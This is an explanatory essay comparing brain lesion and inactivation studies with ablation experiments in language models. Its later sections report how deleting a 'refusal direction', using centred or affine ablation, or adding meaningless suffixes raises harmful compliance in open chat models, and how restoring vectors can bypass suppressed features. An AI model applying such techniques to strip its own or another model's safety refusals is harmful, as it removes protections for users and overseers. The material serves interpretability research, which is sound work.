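They applied the test to the primary visual cortex (V1) of 13 mice that had learned to report faint images. They used light to silence most of V1's activity, at first on a third of trials, which severely reduced the mice's sensitivity to contrast. They then kept the light on for six whole sessions of about an hour each. By the first full day of silencing, the mice were detecting images about as well as they had with V1 working. When the researchers went back to silencing V1 on only a third of trials, the deficit returned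 on the first day, and after four sessions it was as large as at the start.

Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is the default circuit for the task and that other regions can stand in for it. The main rival explanation is that a downstream region repeatedly adjusted to the loss of V1 and then adjusted back. If so, the mice should have done badly at the start of each session of continuous silencing, because V1 worked normally between sessions. But their success rate in the first fifth of a session was as high as at the end of the previous one. This test could miss an adjustment that took only a few minutes. However, the first recovery was much slower, since the mice had still been impaired through half a session of continuous silencing.

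The experiment also shows why permanent lesions are hard to interpret. Seven mice that lost V1 completely recovered only part of their sensitivity. But these mice had also lost many neurons in the visual thalamus, which relays signals from the eyes, so the missing cortex might not have caused the remaining deficit.

### Biases that fade while the neurons stay silent

Quintana's mice needed hours to compensate for the loss of V1, but monkeys can apparently begin to compensate for a loss in MT, the motion area that Newsome stimulated, within a single trial. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) gave MT neurons in two monkeys a protein that silences the neurons under red light. The monkeys judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right, and on half the trials a weak laser suppressed a small cluster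 of neurons with similar preferred directions.

If stimulating such a cluster works like adding dots that move in its preferred direction, suppressing it should work like removing some, and it did, but weakly. When the laser cut activity by more than about 45 per cent, choices shifted away from the preferred direction, an effect equivalent to changing the share of dots moving together by 2.1 percentage points. Stimulation at the two sites described earlier shifted choices by the equivalent of 7.7 and 20.1 points. Fetsch and colleagues found no reliable effect in most of the 23 sessions when they analysed each session whole, because the effect was concentrated in certain trials.

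| Trials | Shift away from the preferred direction (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| First 500 of a session | 3.5 |
| Rest of the session | 0.7 (not significant) |
| Short displays, first 500 trials | 4.7 |
| Displays longer than about 350 ms, first 500 trials | 0.6 (not significant) |

The first two rows come from the ten longest sessions, in which the laser suppressed the neurons by 28 per cent early on and 40 per cent later, so recovery of the neurons does not explain why the bias faded. The lack of an effect on long displays is stranger. Short and long displays came in random order, and the laser suppressed early activity equally in both, so the monkeys could not have known in advance which trials to correct.

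The monkeys also had little reason to learn a correction, since they earned about 4 per cent more rewards with the laser on. Fetsch and colleagues suggest that downstream brain areas treat the suppressed signal as unreliable and draw on other evidence, at first only late in a trial and eventually from its start. They call this explanation speculative. They noticed the fading of the laser's effect while collecting data and analysed it afterwards, so the exact figures are less certain.

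In an earlier experiment, the same group stimulated neurons in one of these monkeys, and the bias stayed stable all session, although older stimulation studies had found that it fades. If the effects of inactivation really do fade faster than those of stimulation, brains may compensate for missing activity more readily than for added activity. That alone could lead stimulation and inactivation experiments to give conflicting results about the same neurons. Fetsch and colleagues could not tell whether the difference came from suppressing the neurons or from using light instead of current.

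### The dispute over LIP

Such a disagreement had already arisen over the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a parietal region involved in choosing where to look. Many LIP neurons fire more as evidence builds up for looking at a particular place. In *Microstimulation of macaque area LIP affects decision-making in a motion discrimination task*, Hanks, Ditterich and Shadlen (2006) stimulated clusters of these neurons while monkeys judged the direction of moving dots and answered with an eye movement. Stimulation made the monkeys choose the target in the neurons' part of the visual field slightly more often, and changed their response times accordingly.

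Ten years later, Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, found that LIP activity closely resembled the accumulation of evidence and correlated strongly with monkeys' choices, yet inactivating LIP had no effect on those choices. UT Austin's summary of the result, *Dr Alex Huk publishes in Nature*, says that signals like those in LIP may reflect processes secondary to the decision. One would expect stimulation to have an effect and inactivation to have none if an area were a redundant part of an OR circuit, but also if the brain never used it.

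Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, suspected that compensation had hidden an effect. They inactivated LIP in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys, using muscimol in three and a drug-activated receptor in the fourth. Two monkeys judged moving dots, and the other two judged which of two targets had appeared first. They first mapped the relevant neurons, then inactivated about 1.5 times as much cortex as earlier studies had.

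In the first 100 trials of the first session, all four monkeys less often chose the side opposite the inactivated hemisphere, which is the side that hemisphere serves. Across all the sessions that began with a clear bias, the monkeys were right about 60 per cent of the time when the correct answer lay on that side, and 80 to 100 per cent when it lay on the other. The gap shrank over a few hundred trials and had nearly vanished by trial 500. The bias also weakened from one session to the next in the three monkeys that received muscimol, though the drug silenced LIP in every session.

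The recovery was specific to the task. When two monkeys chose between treats on their left and right after the experiment, both still strongly favoured the unaffected side. Jeurissen and colleagues do not know what took over. The review *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* describes several candidate areas in both hemispheres, which became more active when monkeys with an inactivated LIP did choose a target on the affected side.

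A fading effect can easily disappear from an average. Suppose inactivation lowers accuracy on one side by 20 percentage points at the start of a session, and the loss shrinks steadily to zero by trial 500. Over 1,500 trials, the average loss is (10 × 500 + 0 × 1,000)/1,500 = 3.3 points, which a small study could easily miss. Jeurissen and colleagues think fading effects and smaller injections explain the earlier null results, and add that Katz's display may have given monkeys less reason to accumulate evidence over time. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the earlier experiment to check.

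Their results are also awkwardly similar to Otchy's, because in both cases a deficit appeared and then faded while the region remained out of action. Otchy and colleagues inferred that the region had not been performing the function, while Jeurissen and colleagues inferred that it had been contributing and that other regions took over. The time course alone is consistent with either interpretation. In the birds, recordings from HVC showed where the disturbance was. In the monkeys, the form of the deficit is some evidence that the region had been contributing, since a general disturbance might make choices erratic but would not obviously push them in the direction that the silenced neurons' tuning predicts. Fetsch's evidence is stronger on this point than Jeurissen's, because the predicted direction depended on the particular cluster of neurons, not just the hemisphere.

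### Two routes to an eye movement

The eye movement system is a clearer example of redundancy. The frontal eye field, in the frontal cortex, and the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, each connect directly to the brainstem circuits that drive rapid eye movements. Bell and Bultitude summarise decades of work in monkeys showing that stimulating either area makes the eyes jump after a short delay. Destroying one area impairs eye movements temporarily, but destroying both causes a lasting impairment. An OR circuit should respond this way, and a researcher who made only single lesions and tested the animals weeks later would have found neither area necessary.

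However, the two routes are less independent than this suggests. When researchers temporarily numbed the superior colliculus and stimulated the frontal eye field, they evoked eye movements in only about half the cases, and the eyes landed in unusually variable places. Bell and Bultitude infer that the frontal route can replace the other only after some reorganisation. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that inactivating part of the superior colliculus delayed eye movements by about 50 milliseconds without preventing them, and that monkeys then needed more evidence before choosing a target on the affected side. Whether the two areas count as redundant therefore depends on how soon after the loss experimenters test the animal, and on whether they measure if it can move its eyes or how quickly it does so.

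### Degeneracy and the case against necessity

Neuroscientists use the term degeneracy for the ability of different neural systems to produce the same behaviour. These systems need not be copies of each other and may differ from person to person. Genon, Reid and colleagues (2018), in *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region*, give the example of remembering that two items belong together. People can store the pair as a single unit or as two linked items, and the second strategy is more likely to involve the hippocampus, so damage there could impair one patient and spare another on the same test. Researchers had once hoped to combine lesion studies with brain imaging to find the areas necessary and sufficient for each task, but degeneracy led many to accept that such areas may not exist.

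The neuroscientist Paul Grobstein went further and argued that lesions can never prove necessity. *Interpreting and validating complexity and causality in lesion-symptom prognoses* (Seghier and Price, 2023) quotes his conclusion that lesion analysis can prove a circuit "adequate to support a behavior but not that it is necessary". If an animal still performs a behaviour after a lesion, the remaining circuits must be adequate for it. If the behaviour disappears, they might still be adequate, because the damage may have changed a distant region in a way that stops them from producing it. Otchy's birds fit this argument almost exactly, because HVC and the rest of the song system could produce a normal song without Nif but did not do so for some hours.

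Older evidence supports Grobstein's view. Seventy years ago, Karl Lashley observed that changing an animal's sensory input or surroundings could often reverse the effects of a lesion, and so could a further lesion. Recovery after a further lesion is hard to explain if the first had removed something indispensable. The animal still had the means to perform the behaviour, but something was suppressing it.

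Seghier and Price accept Grobstein's conclusion where a lesion's effect changes with time, differs between individuals or depends on context. Slonina and colleagues describe an effect that depended on context. Animals that had lost auditory cortex did very badly at telling rising tones from falling ones when both covered the same range of frequencies. They were only mildly impaired when the ranges partly differed, because they could then listen for the frequency at the start or end of the tone.

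Seghier and Price hold that researchers can infer necessity when the relation between lesion and symptom is stable over time and the same in everyone. Small lesions of the brainstem, or of the tract that carries movement commands to the spinal cord, can cause lasting impairments. Most other lasting impairments in patients follow large lesions, so it is hard to tell which part of the damage caused them. Seghier and Price also ask whether a region still counts as necessary if the symptom disappears once other circuits adapt. Because of these difficulties, they prefer to call a region "critical" if damage to it may produce symptoms at some point.

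Their reply refutes the claim that lesions can *never* show necessity, but it supports fewer findings than it might seem to. The deficits in Fetsch's and Jeurissen's monkeys fail the requirement of stability over time because they did not last even a single session. Even a permanent deficit in every individual would show only that the behaviour depends on the region. It would not distinguish an instructive region from a permissive one that nothing can replace.

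### Lesioning every part of a small network

Some of these problems might come from working with living tissue, where the experimenter cannot reach every part and the rest adapts. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, avoided both obstacles by evolving a small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders. The network averaged 337 points, compared with 1,652 for humans and 148 for a program that chose moves at random. They then lesioned all its neurons and connections. Its connection strengths stayed fixed, so it could not adapt.

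Disabling every component of a system may not be enough to show what each one does. Jonas and Kording disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time. Some transistors seemed specific to one video game, because the chip could not start that game without them. Jonas and Kording called this result "grossly misleading", since the transistors performed simple operations and were not dedicated to any game.

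Fakhar and Hilgetag began in the same way, by silencing neurons one at a time and running 512 games for each. Two input neurons seemed to matter most, while silencing neuron 0 made almost no difference. Then they cut connections one at a time. Cutting the connection from neuron 0 back to itself did the most damage and crippled the network, even though silencing neuron 0 had removed that same connection along with its ten others.

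The loop probably mattered because it regulated neuron 0. Without the loop, the neuron would keep sending unregulated signals to the rest of the network, whereas silencing the neuron stops those signals. Lashley's second lesions may have helped animals for a similar reason. The discrepancy in this network came entirely from how its parts interact, and could not be due to recovery or relearning.

To capture such interactions, the researchers also lesioned many combinations of parts and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members. For a part i, it is

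φᵢ = average of [score with S and i working − score with only S working]

where S is the set of parts that come before i in a random ordering of all the parts. Trying every combination would take too long, so they sampled 1,000 orderings. Neuron 0 now ranked as the most important neuron, and its loop accounted for most of its contribution. One input neuron turned out to lower the score on average, which single lesions had not revealed.

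The two-part circuits from earlier show what this method adds and what it loses. Let the score be 1 if the behaviour occurs and 0 if it does not. In half the orderings A comes before B, so the calculation measures how much A adds to the score when B is off. In the other half, it measures how much A adds when B is on.

| Circuit | Loss from removing only A | Loss from removing both | Shapley value of A |
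|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 0 | 1 | (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5 |
| A AND B | 1 | 1 | (0 + 1)/2 = 0.5 |

Lesioning A alone does not reveal its contribution in the OR circuit, while its Shapley value does. But A has the same Shapley value in both circuits, although it is necessary in only one. Fakhar and Hilgetag therefore also examined pairs directly and found several in which a second lesion restored what the first had disrupted.

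The average also includes networks that have lost most of their parts, which may work quite differently from the intact one. Suppose B is a backup that stays idle until A fails. The scores are then the same as in the OR circuit, so A and B each receive a value of 0.5, even though A performs the whole task in the intact network.

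## Deleting a direction from a language model's activations

Researchers delete a direction from a language model's activations to find out whether a behaviour still occurs without it, just as neuroscientists make lesions to test whether a behaviour depends on part of the brain. After the deletion, a model may stop refusing requests because it needs the direction to refuse, but also because the deletion damaged the model in general or removed something else along with its target. If it continues to refuse, it may not need the direction, or the deletion may have removed too little, or later layers may have made up for the loss.

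### What replaces the deleted value

The later layers of a model always receive a vector of the same length, so a researcher cannot leave a gap in it. Every deletion puts some other value in place of the original. There are four common choices:

- Zero ablation sets the whole output of a component, such as an attention head, to zero.
- Mean ablation sets the output to its average over many inputs.
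- Resample ablation inserts the output that the component produced on a different input.
- Directional ablation keeps the vector but projects out one direction, so that the reading along it becomes zero.

The choice can matter a lot unless a component's outputs scatter around zero. Suppose an output has two entries and averages (13, 4) on prompts the model refuses and (10, 0) on prompts it answers. The difference is (3, 4), so the unit direction is r = (0.6, 0.8). The table shows what each edit does to a typical prompt of either kind. The mean is taken over equal numbers of both kinds, and the resampled value comes from another answered prompt.

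| Edit | Refused prompt | Answered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | (13, 4) | (10, 0) |
| Zero ablation | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Mean ablation | (11.5, 2) | (11.5, 2) |
| Resample ablation | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| Directional ablation along r | (6.4, −4.8) | (6.4, −4.8) |

Zero ablation removes the large first entry that both kinds of prompt share, and later layers may depend on that entry for reasons unrelated to refusal. Mean ablation keeps the entry, but the replacement value (11.5, 2) is halfway between the two groups, and perhaps no real prompt produces it. Resample ablation inserts a value that the component produces on a real prompt, but that value may not fit the rest of the run, and the result depends on which prompt the value came from.

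Directional ablation makes the two prompts identical, so the output no longer shows which one the model would have refused. But it moves the answered prompt by 6, more than the distance of 5 between the two groups. That prompt's component along r comes entirely from the shared first entry, so the edit disturbs the prompt even though there was no refusal to delete.

### Deletions that miss their target

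Something similar happens in real models. In *Centered Ablation*, Dang and Ngo (2026) deleted the refusal direction at the last layer of eight chat models. Llama 3.2 3B still began 86 per cent of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal. Gemma 2 9B's output broke down on half of the requests, repeating words such as "Here Here Here".

At the last layer, only two steps remain before the model picks a token. It divides the vector by a measure of its size (normalisation), and converts the result into a score for every token. This makes it possible to calculate the effect of the deletion exactly. Apart from a positive multiplier that leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged,

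new score = old score − √d · cos(h, r) · f

where d is the number of entries in the activation h, and f is a fixed number for each token that measures how strongly the direction promotes it. The cosine determines how hard the edit pushes. In the two-entry example it is 0.81 for the refused prompt and 0.60 for the answered one, so the edit pushes the answered prompt about three-quarters as hard. In Llama 3.2 3B, the cosine averaged 0.32 on harmful prompts and −0.28 on harmless ones. The formula correctly predicted the first token of the edited models' answers on 96.1 per cent of prompts.

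Dang and Ngo correct the problem by removing the shared component from the direction before ablating it. In the example, this turns r into (0, 1). Ablation then changes the refused prompt from (13, 4) to (13, 0) and leaves the answered prompt unchanged. The table gives their results for the three models where the correction made the most difference. An answer counts as changed if its text differs substantially from the unedited model's answer.

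| Model | Harmful compliance, no edit | Standard ablation | Centred ablation | Harmless answers changed, standard | Harmless answers changed, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.7% | 10.3% | 56.7% | 44.2% | 25.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2% | 33.6% | 62.6% | 45.8% | 33.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.1% | 14.4% | 14.0% | 73.2% | 32.8% |

With only the standard method, a researcher could easily have concluded that refusal in Llama 3.2 3B hardly depends on this direction. In Gemma 2 9B, the correction cut the share of broken outputs from 50 to 1 per cent but did not make the model more compliant. The model usually no longer opened with a refusal, but in 116 of 240 answers it went on to deflect the request.

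*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* proposed another correction, which uses the original direction but sets the reading along it to the harmless average instead of zero. In Llama 3.2 3B, this raised compliance further, to 69.1 per cent, but it changed 71.7 per cent of harmless answers. In the example, a harmless prompt at (14, 0) has a reading of 8.4, which is 2.4 above the harmless average of 6. The edit removes that excess even though it has nothing to do with refusal, which may be why so many harmless answers changed.

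A direction can also separate harmful from harmless prompts well, yet have little effect on behaviour when deleted. Dang and Ngo tried linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method that favours consistent differences between two groups even when the differences are small. In Gemma 2 9B, a harmful prompt scored higher than a harmless one along the resulting direction 95 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the difference of means. Deleting the direction raised harmful compliance only from 2.1 to 2.9 per cent. In all three models where they tried it, this was the least effective of the directions they had fitted to separate the two sets of prompts. It mainly affected the scores of tokens unrelated to refusal.

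Their experiments with emotion show that a deletion can fail because the direction was poorly chosen. They built a direction for anger by comparing angry stories with stories about other emotions. In all eight models, this direction mostly promoted closing quotation marks, because the angry characters tended to shout. Deleting it removed the dialogue, and the anger moved into the narration. In Qwen2.5 7B, even deletion at three times the normal strength reduced the share of stories that a judge model labelled angry only from 90 to 88 per cent. This is very weak evidence about whether the model has an internal representation of anger.

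All of these experiments edited only the last layer, so there were no later layers to react to the change. Many studies delete directions from earlier layers, where the exact formula no longer holds and the rest of the model may compensate for the deletion.

### Compensation within a single run

*The Hydra Effect* by McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) was an early systematic study of this compensation. They used a model with seven billion parameters and 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured how much each layer's output directly raised the score of the model's top answer. They then replaced that output with the layer's outputs from 15 other prompts and measured how far the score fell.

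On most prompts and at most layers, deleting a layer lowered the top answer's score by less than the layer's direct contribution. The fall should have been at least that large, because later layers also lose an input they may need. But some later layers compensated. When the researchers deleted attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more than usual. Some late MLPs normally lower the top answer's score, and after a deletion they lowered it less. At the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score, so deleting a layer that had contributed 5 points would have lowered the score by only about 1.5.

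Google DeepMind trained this model without dropout, which researchers had previously suspected of making networks compensate for missing parts. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training. McGrath and colleagues speculate that ordinary training sometimes breaks parts of a network by accident, which would favour robustness in the same way.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on factual prompts. They defined self-repair as

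self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 and deleting it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. In a million tokens of text, they found self-repair for many heads, especially in later layers, but it was incomplete and varied widely from token to token for the same head. Sometimes the model did better without the head.

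Perhaps 30 per cent of the repair came from normalisation alone. Deleting a head's output tends to make the final vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the correct token has a score of 12, of which the head contributes 0.5. If the remaining 11.5 grows by 2 per cent, the score becomes 11.73, so the deletion lowers the score by 0.27 instead of 0.5. This part of self-repair is not evidence of redundancy, because no other head has replaced the deleted output.

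The type of ablation affects this rescaling. Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in a small model and looked at the tokens where it had contributed most. The vector shrank on 91 per cent of these tokens with resample ablation, 99 per cent with mean ablation and all of them with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head sometimes raised the correct token's score, even though that head had been promoting the token.

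Any compensation for a deleted direction is present in a language model from the first prompt, whereas most recovery in brains takes time. The birds that lost Nif needed hours to sing normally again, and the monkeys' bias after LIP inactivation faded over several hundred trials. A language model's parameters do not change during a run, so it does not learn from the deletion. Its later layers compute their outputs from altered inputs, and any compensation they provide disappears when the researcher switches off the edit. The closest parallel among the brain experiments is the correction that monkeys seemed to make within a single trial when a laser suppressed MT.

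A neuroscientist can test an animal soon after a lesion, before it has had time to adapt. A model has no such early period, but a researcher can hold the later layers' outputs at their unedited values and measure the effect the deletion would have had without compensation by those layers. It remains uncertain how far these findings apply to directions, because both studies deleted layers or heads, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether the same effect exists for features.

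### Restoring a behaviour while its features stay suppressed

Even when a deletion stops a behaviour, the model may still be able to produce it another way. Cui, Shen and Yang (2026), in *SAE Interventions are Unreliable*, searched for such alternatives. They started with prompts where they had suppressed a behaviour by fixing certain sparse-autoencoder features at chosen values. With those features still fixed, they used the model's gradients to look for a small extra vector for each prompt that would bring the behaviour back. They restricted the search to vectors that should leave the fixed features almost unchanged.

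In one test, the researchers suppressed features related to biology, which made a model give wrong answers to multiple-choice questions it had previously got right. The extra vectors restored 90 of 91 correct answers with no measurable change in the suppressed features. In another test, they raised refusal features in a two-billion-parameter Gemma model until it refused 24 harmful requests it had previously answered. The extra vectors stopped 23 of these refusals while shifting the fixed features by about 13 per cent of their size. But only 15 of the 24 new answers resembled the model's original ones, so counting refusals makes the recovery look more complete than it was.

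A sparse autoencoder never exactly reproduces an activation, and researchers usually add the remainder back after they edit the features. Cui and colleagues found that this remainder produced most of the recovery. When they added only the part of each vector that the autoencoder could not reconstruct, 23 of the 24 refusals still stopped. Adding only the changes to other, unfixed features stopped 2. Monitoring every feature in the autoencoder would therefore have missed most of what restored the behaviour.

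These results show that the chosen features were not the only possible route to the behaviour. They do not show self-repair, because the model recovered only after the researchers added a vector designed to restore the behaviour. As in other addition experiments, the vector may have forced a route the model never uses, like Z in the earlier circuit. So the model may still have relied on the suppressed features before the edit. For a developer who wants to block a dangerous behaviour, it matters more that another route exists.

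### Deletions that remove too much

The opposite error is to conclude that a model needs a direction when deleting it has only damaged the model. This can happen when a classifier labels broken outputs as harmful. Dang and Ngo gave Gemma's broken outputs to two AI classifiers that researchers commonly use to detect harmful answers. One labelled 1.7 per cent of them harmful and the other 98.3 per cent, although the two agreed on fluent text. With the second classifier's labels, standard ablation raised harmful compliance to 64.8 per cent, but the figure was 15.8 per cent after the researchers counted broken outputs as failures.

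A general knowledge test may not show the damage either. In Gemma 2 2B, standard ablation substantially changed 88 per cent of harmless answers, but the model's score on MMLU moved by less than one percentage point. A multiple-choice test checks only which of four letters the model ranks highest, and that can stay the same while most of its prose changes.

A deletion can also leave the model working well but remove more than its target. Suppose features A and B have directions with a cosine similarity of 0.5, and an activation contains 4 units of B and nothing else. Its reading along A is 4 × 0.5 = 2. Deleting A's direction subtracts those 2 units, which lowers the reading along B by 2 × 0.5 = 1, from 4 to 3. Deleting A's direction will therefore weaken a behaviour that depends on B. The same can happen when a direction computed as a difference of means includes more than the intended concept.

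*Amnesic Probing* (2021), by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, was an early attempt to deal with these problems. They trained a simple classifier to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations of the language model BERT. They projected out the directions the classifier used, trained another, and repeated this until no such classifier could read the property. Then they measured how much worse BERT had become at predicting words. How easily a classifier could read a property poorly predicted how much deleting it worsened BERT's performance. Dang and Ngo later found much the same for refusal.

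The damage depends partly on how many directions the researcher deletes, so Elazar and colleagues compared each result with the effect of deleting the same number of random directions. They also gave the model back the correct labels for the deleted property, with some retraining, to see whether its predictions recovered. If the predictions recovered, the loss of that property explained the damage better than the loss of whatever else the deletion had removed.

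Deleting a random direction has since become a common control. When Dang and Ngo tried it, harmful compliance rose from 11.7 to 12.5 per cent in Qwen2.5 7B and from 9.2 to 11.2 per cent in Llama 3.1 8B, and did not change in Gemma 2 9B. This rules out the possibility that deleting any direction would stop refusals. But, as with Vu and Nguyen's random rotations, the random edit is much smaller than the one it is compared with. A random direction typically accounts for about 1.7 per cent of the length of one of Qwen's activations, while the refusal direction accounted for about 53 per cent on harmful prompts. An equal-norm control would subtract a random vector as long as the component removed by deleting the refusal direction. A stricter control would delete an unrelated direction along which the activations have equally large components.

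### Deleting one head can reverse an answer

In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction*, Stöhr, Kniesel and Ropinski (2026) tested both necessity and sufficiency in three models that answer questions about images. They showed each model two objects and asked, for example, whether one was to the left or right of the other. A matching image had the objects swapped. They ranked the attention heads by how far activation patching of each one between the two images shifted the answer. They then deleted the highest-ranked heads by mean ablation, with separate means for image and text tokens. The table shows the median number of heads, over twelve sets of images, that they had to delete to remove at least 90 per cent of the model's preference for its original answer.

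| Model | Heads in the language part | Highest-ranked heads deleted | Random heads deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 272 | 1 | 91 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 832 | 7 | 208 |
| InternVL3.5 4B | 1,152 | 12 | 576 |

Deleting the same number of random heads had little effect, so general damage cannot explain these results. In Gemma, deleting the top one or two heads reversed the model's preference on some sets of images. General damage might make the model's answers random, but it gives no reason to expect a consistent preference for the wrong answer. Stöhr and colleagues suggest that lower-ranked heads opposed the top one. For example, if the top head contributes 6 points towards "left" and the others together contribute 2 points towards "right", the intact model favours "left" by 4. Deleting the top head leaves a preference of 2 for "right".

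When the researchers deleted up to four heads, the reversed preference faded to roughly zero. They describe this as partly restoring the original behaviour, but a preference of zero means the model favours neither answer, so the further deletions did not bring back the correct response.

For the sufficiency test, they kept the highest-ranked heads and deleted all the others. No small set preserved the behaviour in any of the models. More than half of it survived only when they kept at least 71 per cent of the heads, and random sets did about as well. This fits an AND circuit, in which the top heads are necessary but need many others. However, the test is severe, because keeping only seven heads in Ministral means deleting 825, including any that the model needs to understand the question or produce a word. The failure therefore doesn't show that the deleted heads help work out where the objects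 are. Joshi and colleagues are similarly cautious about necessity. They think such an ablation supports a claim about that particular edit on the prompts tested, but doesn't show that the model computes the behaviour in one unique place.

Testing heads one at a time also missed the importance of the vision encoder, which turns the image into vectors for the language part. No single head in the encoder of Ministral or InternVL shifted the answer by more than 2.5 per cent of the difference between the two runs, but copying the encoder's entire output shifted it by 98 to 100 per cent. The information about position is probably spread across many heads.

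## Refusal and other behaviours put to both tests

The best-known claim that a direction passes both tests is about refusal. Arditi and colleagues based it on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Later studies found other directions that also work, and kinds of refusal that remain after the direction is deleted.

### One direction in thirteen models

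For each model, Arditi and colleagues subtracted the mean activation on 128 harmless requests from the mean on 128 harmful ones, at every layer and at each token between the request and the answer. They compared the resulting directions on 32 further requests of each kind. They chose the one that best stopped refusals when deleted and caused them when added, without changing much else.

Both edits worked on new requests. The unedited models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. Deleting the direction made them refuse less often and give unsafe answers. Adding it made them refuse harmless instructions; for example, when asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that yoga could be dangerous. The researchers counted stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" and used a classifier to check for harmful content, because a garbled answer contains no apology and would otherwise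 be counted as compliance.

The data support "sufficient" fairly well for these prompts. The added vector was exactly as long as the difference between the two means, so at the layer and token where the researchers computed it, it moves the average harmless prompt only as far as the average harmful one. However, they added it at every token, including tokens where such a shift may never occur naturally.

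The claim of necessity needs a qualification. In another test, the researchers made a permanent edit equivalent to the deletion and gave the edited models 159 harmful requests, with and without each model's default system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation). The table gives the percentage of requests that received a harmful answer.

| Model | No edit, default instructions | Deletion, default instructions | Deletion, no instructions |
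|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 22.6 | 79.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.5 | 6.9 | 61.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.0 | 4.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0 | 79.2 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5 | 84.3 | 74.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5 | 78.0 | 79.2 |

Llama 2's default instructions contain explicit safety guidelines, while Qwen's are minimal. With the guidelines in place, the largest Llama 2 model almost never gave a harmful answer, even with the direction removed. Further analysis suggested that the wording of the instructions does not fully explain the difference between the two model families. In Mackie's formula, the guidelines seem to add Y, another way to produce refusal, so removing A no longer prevents it.

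The deletion did little general damage. Scores on tests of knowledge, science questions and arithmetic mostly stayed within the margin of error. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, which asks about misconceptions, fell in every model, by 1.0 to 3.5 percentage points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues point out that the test's questions on stereotypes and conspiracies are close to what models refuse, so the intended effect may account for part of this drop.

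In the claim that a single direction mediates refusal, the word "single" has the least support. Arditi and colleagues kept one candidate direction per model and did not check whether a second would also have passed. They describe their work as more of an existence proof, and acknowledge that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal.

Some evidence does not depend on editing activations. Adding certain meaningless strings to the end of a harmful request makes a model comply. In Qwen 1.8B, one such string lowered the reading along the refusal direction to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The attention heads that contributed most to the reading had shifted their attention from the request to the string. The reading and the behaviour changed together within the natural range, as expected if the model uses the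 direction. But this was one string in one small model, and the string may also have changed other things that matter for refusal.

### Several directions that each work

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for the alternatives. They used gradients to search directly for directions that pass both tests and leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then extended the search to whole regions of directions, called concept cones. A cone contains every mixture

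r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero

where the b's are directions at right angles to each other. If refusal depended on only one direction, a cone with several dimensions should contain many that fail.

The researchers drew 256 directions from each cone and deleted them one at a time. They found working cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the researchers added dimensions, the least effective directions got worse. Larger Qwen models supported larger cones.

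A simple threshold can explain this result, whereas an OR circuit would not produce it, because deleting one redundant part leaves the behaviour intact. Suppose a model refuses whenever x + y is above 6, where x and y are its readings along two perpendicular directions.

| Prompt | Readings (x, y) | Sum | Sum after deleting x | Sum after adding 5 to x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | (1, 1) | 2, answers | 1, answers | 7, refuses |
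| Harmful | (4, 4) | 8, refuses | 4, answers | 13, refuses |
| Blatantly harmful | (7, 7) | 14, refuses | 7, refuses | 19, refuses |

Judged by the first two prompts, x and y are each necessary and sufficient. On the third prompt, either can sustain the refusal without the other. A direction can therefore look necessary or redundant under the same mechanism, depending on how strongly the test prompts provoke a refusal. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a general version of the redundant case for a simplified model. In that model, copying in any one of several carriers of a decision can reverse the decision even though removing any one of them does not, because the two effects depend on different quantities.

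Directions at right angles may still depend on each other. Deleting one leaves the activation's component along the other unchanged at that point, but later layers compute from the altered activation. When Wollschläger and colleagues deleted the difference-of-means direction, the activations' alignment with a second refusal direction fell in later layers. Deleting the second direction likewise reduced alignment with the first. They therefore introduced a stricter requirement, representational independence, which holds only if deleting either direction leaves the activations' cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer.

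They found several directions that approximately met this requirement. Deleting any one of them produced harmful answers more often than deleting a random direction, though the directions found later had weaker effects. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting more of them together worked better, and deleting four or more outperformed deleting the difference-of-means direction. Deleting several difference-of-means directions from different layers did not produce a similar improvement. This is good evidence that the independent directions contribute separately, as x and y do in the example.

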